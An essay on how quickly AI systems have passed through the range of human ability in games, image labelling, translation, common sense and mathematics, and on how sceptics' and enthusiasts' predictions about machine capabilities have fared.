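If the gap between apes and people is large and the gap between one person and another is small, machines should pass through the human range quickly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, says in *My Childhood Role Model* that the distance from the village idiot to Einstein is "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Their brains have the same parts, and a chimpanzee could not tell which was cleverer. When he showed his scale of intelligence at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be far to the right.

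The research group AI Impacts tested the idea by looking at how long machines had taken to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people:

| Task | Machines reached beginner level | Machines matched or passed the best people | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

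The early dates are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes the 1957 rating from an unsourced graph by Hans Moravec. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) relies on informed guesses for the 1980s, when Go programs rarely played in tournaments. Even if these dates were wrong by ten years, machines would have taken decades to cross the human range in all three games.

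The ImageNet figure differs from the others because few people practise the task, which is to label a photograph with five guesses allowed, so nobody knows how good the best could become. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses five untrained volunteers for its beginner level and the better of two trained people for its top level. If thousands competed at labelling photographs for a living, as they do at chess, the human range would probably be wider and machines would have taken longer to cross it.

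The figures for the games are evidence against a simple version of Yudkowsky's claim, in which machines pass through the human range almost overnight. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander discusses several ways to reconcile the claim with the figures. One is that people did not evolve to play chess. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful computer that a child can use only to play *Minecraft*. She can build a calculator out of blocks in the game, but it will be far slower than the computer itself. Bad chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, and may play almost as badly as anyone can. Differences between people would then look larger in chess than they really are. Alexander doubts that this is the whole answer, because driving uses sight and movement, which did evolve, and self-driving cars still seemed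 to him stuck between the worst and the best human drivers.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, rejects the argument that AI will move quickly through the range of human ability because human brains are so similar. In Grace (2015), *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, she imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. The slow cars look almost the same as the fast ones, and a mechanic could repair one in an afternoon. But someone building a car from scratch who had just matched the speed of a broken one might still be two centuries away from a working rocket car. Similarly, harmful mutations may make some people less able than others without changing the design of their brains. The comparison convincingly shows that even when two machines have similar designs, matching the slower one doesn't make it easy to match the faster one. It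 doesn't show that progress will be slow, and Grace doesn't claim that it does.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds measures on which people differ enormously. In one study, the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the contestants scored zero and someone scored 100. But these figures measure performance, which also depends on training and effort. Yudkowsky was talking about brain designs, so both he and AI Impacts could be right.

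Which of two steps in intelligence is larger can also depend on whether we compare scores by ratio or by difference. Alexander mentions a measure of brain size relative to body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. Going from mouse to chimpanzee multiplies the score by five but adds only 2 points, while going from chimpanzee to person multiplies it by three and adds 5 points.

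Recent language models have moved through the human range faster than the chess programs did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that models have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, specialists scored 65% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the specialists about a year later. The time a machine takes to cross the human range depends on how fast machines are improving as well as on how wide the range is, and companies now spend vastly more on AI than anyone spent on chess programs. The faster progress therefore does not show that the human range is narrow in science and wide in chess.

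General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tries to measure the range of human ability directly by putting people and models on one scale of technical ability. Average people score 0.55, specialists 2.54 and top performers 4.53, so top performers are as far above specialists as specialists are above average people. According to the paper's trend line, models passed average people in December 2022 and specialists in May 2025, and will reach top performers around October 2027. These dates are rough because the scores for most of the human groups are based on only two to four results.

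This ordering appears only without eight tests that are easy for people and hard for machines. With them included, average people ranked above the specialists, mainly because the specialists had not taken those tests. A follow-up, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), therefore replaced the single scale with four. In late August 2026, just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled generalists at long practical tasks. At abstract puzzles, they were probably above average people but below experts.

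### Progress beyond the best people

Chess programs show no sign of having improved more slowly as they approached and passed the best human players. We would expect a slowdown if human level were a natural limit on ability. Figures from AI Impacts imply that the top program's rating rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year, and then to 3558 by 2020, or about 47 points a year. Under the usual rating formula, that 656-point lead means the 2020 program would score about 98% against the 2006 one. Computer ratings come mostly from games between programs, so they may not match human ratings exactly.

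Go programs also kept improving. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Progress in draughts did reach a limit, but the limit was perfect play, not human ability. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, researchers worked out in 2007 how either side can always force a draw from the starting position, 13 years after a program had drawn level with the best player. A program that plays perfectly can improve only by getting better at exploiting weaker opponents' mistakes.

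Progress on ImageNet did slow after machines passed the trained human in 2015. By then the best system was wrong on only 4.5% of the pictures, which left little room for improvement, and some of those errors may have come from doubtful labels. Progress on any test with a maximum score will slow like this near the top. If the best people also score near the top, machines will seem to have stopped at human level. To distinguish a limit on machines from a limit on the test, we need a measure with plenty of room above the best human score, such as chess ratings.

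It is too early to run the same check on most abilities of language models, because in many of them the models have only recently caught up with experts or are still behind. The follow-up study found no sign that progress in the best models was slowing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that several measures began to rise faster around 2024, when companies released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It warns that the gains may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Models also depend most on human judgement for those tasks, so a slowdown at human level would be most likely to appear there.

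## How earlier dividing lines have fared

Many sceptics have predicted what machines would not be able to do, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions. Some said machines would never do a task, some that they would not do it by a certain method, and others only that they would not do it soon. The wording matters because a success after forty years refutes a prediction of "never" but not one of "not soon".

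### Translation and the box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who named the first-step fallacy, worked on machine translation in the 1950s and came to think that its main goal was hopeless. His 1960 paper, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, uses the example "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy called Little John found his toy box. Readers know at once that this pen is a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work that out.

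His reason was that readers cannot work out the meaning of "pen" from the surrounding words alone. They also have to know that a toy box is smaller than a playpen and larger than a writing pen. When colleagues suggested giving the machine this knowledge, he replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia. He called that idea "utterly chimerical" because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and he knew of no serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

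In the same paper, Bar-Hillel was less absolute about translation as a whole, ruling out fully automatic, high-quality translation only for "the foreseeable future". But two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific texts.

He was right that it would not happen soon. For decades, anyone who wanted a good machine translation had to pay a person to correct it, as he had advised. But both of his "never" claims have turned out to be wrong. In *You, human*, the translator Farrell (2024) asked three systems to translate the story into Italian. GPT-4 chose the word for a writing pen, but Google Translate and DeepL chose a word for an enclosure.

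The claim about quality failed at around the same time. At WMT, a yearly competition held by researchers, judges rate machine and human translations without being limited to a single correct answer. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that a human translation came first for five of the six language pairs examined from 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three from 2024. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers then picked harder documents, but that human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs.

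The human translators in these comparisons were not always very good. Depending on the language pair, between 19% and 87% of the human-translated passages that Kim and her co-authors examined contained at least one error. The results therefore show that machines can approach qualified translators, but not that they can beat the best ones. They also provide little evidence about literature. According to Time's *Science*, Bar-Hillel gave up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of a real literary work. Bar-Hillel (1954) explains in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* that a novel's translator needs imagination and some knowledge of the author's life and times. Literary texts were the easiest for machines in 2025, but the English literary text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction website.

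*Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) identifies where Bar-Hillel went wrong. He was right that nobody could write down all the knowledge a translator needs, but programs can instead learn from large amounts of ordinary text. He had considered statistics, and his longer report, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), has a section criticising people who overestimated them.

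### Chess and poker

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that some programs might beat anyone at chess, but that they would not be only chess programs. They would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because they were bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. The prediction implied that no narrow program could play so well. Hofstadter called it a speculation and said his opinions might change.

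The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed Hofstadter's prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in their first match, in 1996. Davis already considered the prediction disproved, since Deep Blue could beat almost anyone at chess but could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" He still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game and working out where the program was weak, which the program could not do.

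Deep Blue won the rematch a year later. Davis had allowed for this by adding that a reasoner who can think abstractly would still be far more creative, whatever happened at chess. That may be true, but chess results could no longer support it.

Hofstadter was unimpressed by Deep Blue. In a profile excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he asks "So what?", because the program's chess reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a board. This is a reasonable complaint from someone who wants to understand the mind, but in 1979 he had thought that a program would need general intelligence to play chess that well. Language models changed his mind much more. In a 2023 interview he said that their progress had surprised and terrified him, and that AI might make humanity almost insignificant.

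Developers also misjudge what a task requires. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a poker program from 2002 that lost to a strong player because it did not adapt to its opponents. Its developers mistakenly concluded that modelling the opponent would "almost certainly be necessary" to surpass all human players, which was plausible because poker seems to be about reading people.

In 2015, however, researchers at the same university introduced Cepheus, which plays one form of poker so well that nobody can expect to beat it. It follows a fixed strategy computed in advance. A simpler game shows why this can work. If you choose rock, paper or scissors at random, each a third of the time, no opponent can beat you in the long run, even if you know nothing about them. Studying a weak opponent can help you win more, but you don't need to do it to avoid losing.

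### Common sense

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense that he hoped would be hard to pass by tricks. It consists of pairs of sentences called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) gives the example "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Davis argued that counting words should not help, since there is no reason for "large" to occur more often with "trophy" than with "suitcase". Someone translating the sentence into French must also work out what "it" refers to, because the French words for trophy and suitcase have different genders and so take different pronouns.

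The first system to do better than guessing on the Winograd Schema Challenge scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). A year later, another scored 90.1%, about as well as people. The successful systems were language models with extra training on problems of this kind. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) titled their paper *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, conceding that machines had beaten the test, although Davis and his co-author Gary Marcus are sceptical about language models.

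*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* argues that systems could exploit weaknesses in the test without having the intelligence it was meant to detect. This may well be true, but it would mean that people were wrong to think the test's sentences required common sense. If the sentences did require it, then the systems had some common sense.

LeCun made a more specific prediction in early 2022, in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Yann LeCun*. He said that the best AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. His example was that when somebody pushes a table, an object resting on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this, and concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however powerful it was.

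Within about a year, chatbots could answer this question. LeCun may have put the answer into writing by then, since people publish transcripts of such interviews, but models can also answer variations, such as what happens to a cup when someone carries its tray upstairs. Text can imply such facts without stating them, because people write about luggage on trolleys and plates that slide off a tilted tray.

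LeCun (2026) writes that he had not expected such a simple form of prediction to work so well for text. But he maintains his broader case against language models. In Gamble, *AI for the Real World*, he says that for everyday matters that need a little common sense, and certainly for planning, these models are "never going to get there". This claim is harder to check than his example of the table, because he does not say which everyday matters he means.

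### Research mathematics

Every problem in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, has a definite answer that a computer can check. In 2024 Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems then in the test and expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. Epoch later added Tier 4, an even harder set of 50 problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them.

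In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 too easy to be useful. If the harder problems are a guide, the "several years" Tao predicted turned out to be less than two.

The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected or removed them. But the errors cannot explain most of the rise. Even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems were faulty, and the 2025 model had solved every faulty one without getting credit, its true score would have been only about 47%.

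A better reason for caution is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems, so Astra's score alone might not show how well it does on unfamiliar mathematics. That worry does not apply to the Erdős problems that Astra solved for Epoch, since nobody had a solution to leak.

### The AI effect

After each of these successes, some people said that the task had not needed intelligence. In her history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck calls it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Programs that recognise speech or read printed text were once AI research and are now ordinary software. By this account, AI can look like a long series of failures because people stop calling the successes AI.

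The roboticist Rodney Brooks described a different cause in 2002. He said that once people understand how a system does something, it no longer seems magical, and they call it mere computation. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed up this habit by saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Hofstadter quotes him in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, where he also predicts that a chess champion would need general intelligence.

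The reaction that Brooks describes is a bad argument if it assumes that a system can't be intelligent once we understand how it works. Neuroscientists may one day understand how brains produce thought, and that will not make people less intelligent. But finding out how a system works can show that its success was less general than it seemed.

Skill at chess is a good sign of wider abilities in people, because anyone who can play it can also learn a language, make a plan and find the way home. Before computers, nobody had seen strong chess without these abilities. Deep Blue played strong chess without them, which showed that skill at chess is not a sign of general intelligence in machines.

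A writer in Scientific American reports a friend's view that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. They probably would have, at least at first. But they would also have assumed that anything able to discuss physics fluently could remember what it learned at work last week, as every physicist can. They might reasonably have changed their minds when they found that it couldn't.

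### Fair revision and evasion

Hofstadter's prediction about chess follows from two premises:

1. Beating every human player requires general intelligence.
2. A program that only plays chess does not have general intelligence.
3. So no such program will beat every human player.

Since the conclusion was false, at least one premise was too. Nearly everyone gave up the first, that chess requires general intelligence. They were right to, because it would be absurd to say that Deep Blue had general intelligence all along. Giving up the premise was not dishonest, but the forecast still failed, and that should make people less confident in the theory behind it.

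The more strongly a theory ruled out a result, the more confidence in it should fall when that result occurs. Suppose someone is 50% confident in a theory under which machines have a 5% chance of passing a certain test within ten years, and that the chance is 60% under the rival theory. If a machine passes, the odds against the first theory rise from even to 12 to 1, so confidence in it should fall to about 8%. If the chance under the first theory had been 50%, confidence should fall only to about 45%. People who were sure that machines would fail should therefore lose more confidence in their theory than people who only doubted that machines would succeed.

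A sceptic who gives a test less weight after AI passes it, but stays fully confident in their theory, is being evasive. Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of doing this after each success. The charge is fair against anyone who does it, but one sceptic's mistake need not count against another's theory. For example, Bar-Hillel's mistake about encyclopedias is no evidence against Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem.

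In each failed prediction, someone was confident about what a task required, and engineers then found another way to do it. Bar-Hillel thought that translation needed a list of facts and inferences, Hofstadter that chess needed general intelligence, and LeCun that knowing how tables behave needed more than text. So when someone claims that a task requires some special ability, it is reasonable to ask for better evidence than the fact that people use that ability to do it.

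Farrell's article shows how hard it is to concede a point. He argues that Bar-Hillel was right even though two systems interpreted "pen" as an enclosure, because little John might live on a farm and have found his box in a sheep pen. But a sheep pen is also an enclosure, and Bar-Hillel had said that no program could tell that the pen was an enclosure rather than a writing tool.

A better defence of Bar-Hillel is that the systems might have chosen the right word without considering size. He suggested a way to check this. A program that relies on associations between words would take "pen" to mean a writing pen both in "The pen was in the inkstand" and in "The inkstand was in the pen", which is right only in the first. Translation systems from around 2023 sometimes failed such tests. Three of the six systems compared in *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* translated "has stopped working",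 said of a mechanic who repairs clocks, with a French verb suited to a machine that has broken down.

In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus stands by his 2019 objection that language models have no robust model of how events unfold over time. He has not changed his criteria, but in 2019 he supported the objection with foolish answers from GPT-2, a far weaker model than any in use today. To keep the objection testable, he has to say which mistakes better models will still make. The list of ten tasks he drew up with Miles Brundage does roughly that. ARC Prize also revised its view fairly when it admitted that it had expected machines to keep needing more moves than people in unfamiliar games.

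### Forecasts by enthusiasts

People who expected machines to succeed have often been just as wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, although Simon, unlike Hofstadter, was right about the kind of program that could do it.

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. He had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic, and he expected the rest of human work to yield to similar methods. In 1985 computers still could not reliably recognise a chair in a photograph. Like the sceptics, Simon had misjudged what the remaining tasks required.

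Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American medical centre, employed about 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton then said that he had been thinking only of interpreting images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors, talk to patients and carry out procedures, so a program that reads scans as well as they do can do only part of their job.

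Some people have announced that a model would be AGI before the model existed. In March 2023 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that he had heard GPT-5 would finish training that December, and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. The rumor spread widely. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Sam Altman said it still lacked something important, the ability to keep learning after release. Elon Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. At the end of 2025, the best models still could not do many jobs that ordinary people do.

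We should treat these failures the same way as the sceptics' failures. Hinton could fairly say that he confused one task with a whole job, but his mistake should make people less willing to infer that machines will soon take over a job because they have succeeded at one of its tasks.

### Lines that machines had not clearly crossed

Open-ended research was still beyond AI systems in a small trial reported in July 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested on only one of the two questions, did about as well.

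The trial suggests that the hard part was deciding what to investigate and what the results showed, and nothing like a proof checker exists for those decisions. But two cases are very few, and companies have since released stronger models. It is also unclear how well people would have done, since NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions.

Household work is another example. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that machines could not learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* likewise rates machines below people at handling objects, except in specific tasks.

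When 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators remotely guide the robot through chores it did not know. Claims about Fable 5.2 and robots suggest that this is changing, but they come from Anthropic itself and are based partly on simulations. There is still little independent evidence that a robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen as reliably as a child.

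Whether driving still separates people from machines depends on whether the test is being able to drive or learning to drive quickly. In 2022 LeCun pointed out that most teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars could not learn to drive properly even with millions of hours of simulated practice. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but they needed vastly more practice than a teenager, so his point about how quickly people learn still holds.

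In January 2025, LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use models of the kind behind ChatGPT, according to Vulcan Post's *Within 5 years, nobody in their right mind will use the models*. People can check this in 2030 if they agree on whether the models in use then are of the same kind.

### Which predictions people remember

A list of famous predictions is a poor guide to how often either side is right, because people like to retell failures such as "They said it would never fly" but rarely retell a correct prediction that some product would not work well for another five years. Suppose sceptics make 1,000 predictions and 900 come true. If people later repeat half of the wrong ones but only 1% of the right ones, they will hear about 50 failures and 9 successes. Sceptics will seem to be wrong about 85% of the time, when they were wrong 10% of the time.

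Predictions without a date create a further bias. Unless someone proves that a task is impossible, the claim that machines will never do it can be settled only by a machine doing it, which refutes the claim. A list of such claims that events have settled will therefore contain only failures, however good the sceptics' judgement was. The bias is reversed for claims that machines will eventually do something, because events can confirm them but never refute them.

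Only predictions with dates can be compared fairly, and the ones described here are too few and too famous for that. Researchers would need to collect forecasts from both sides before anyone knew the results, including the dull ones, and count how many came true. Even a complete count would not show how soon machines will do the remaining tasks. Many attempts at those tasks have already failed, so they are likely to be harder than the ones machines have mastered.
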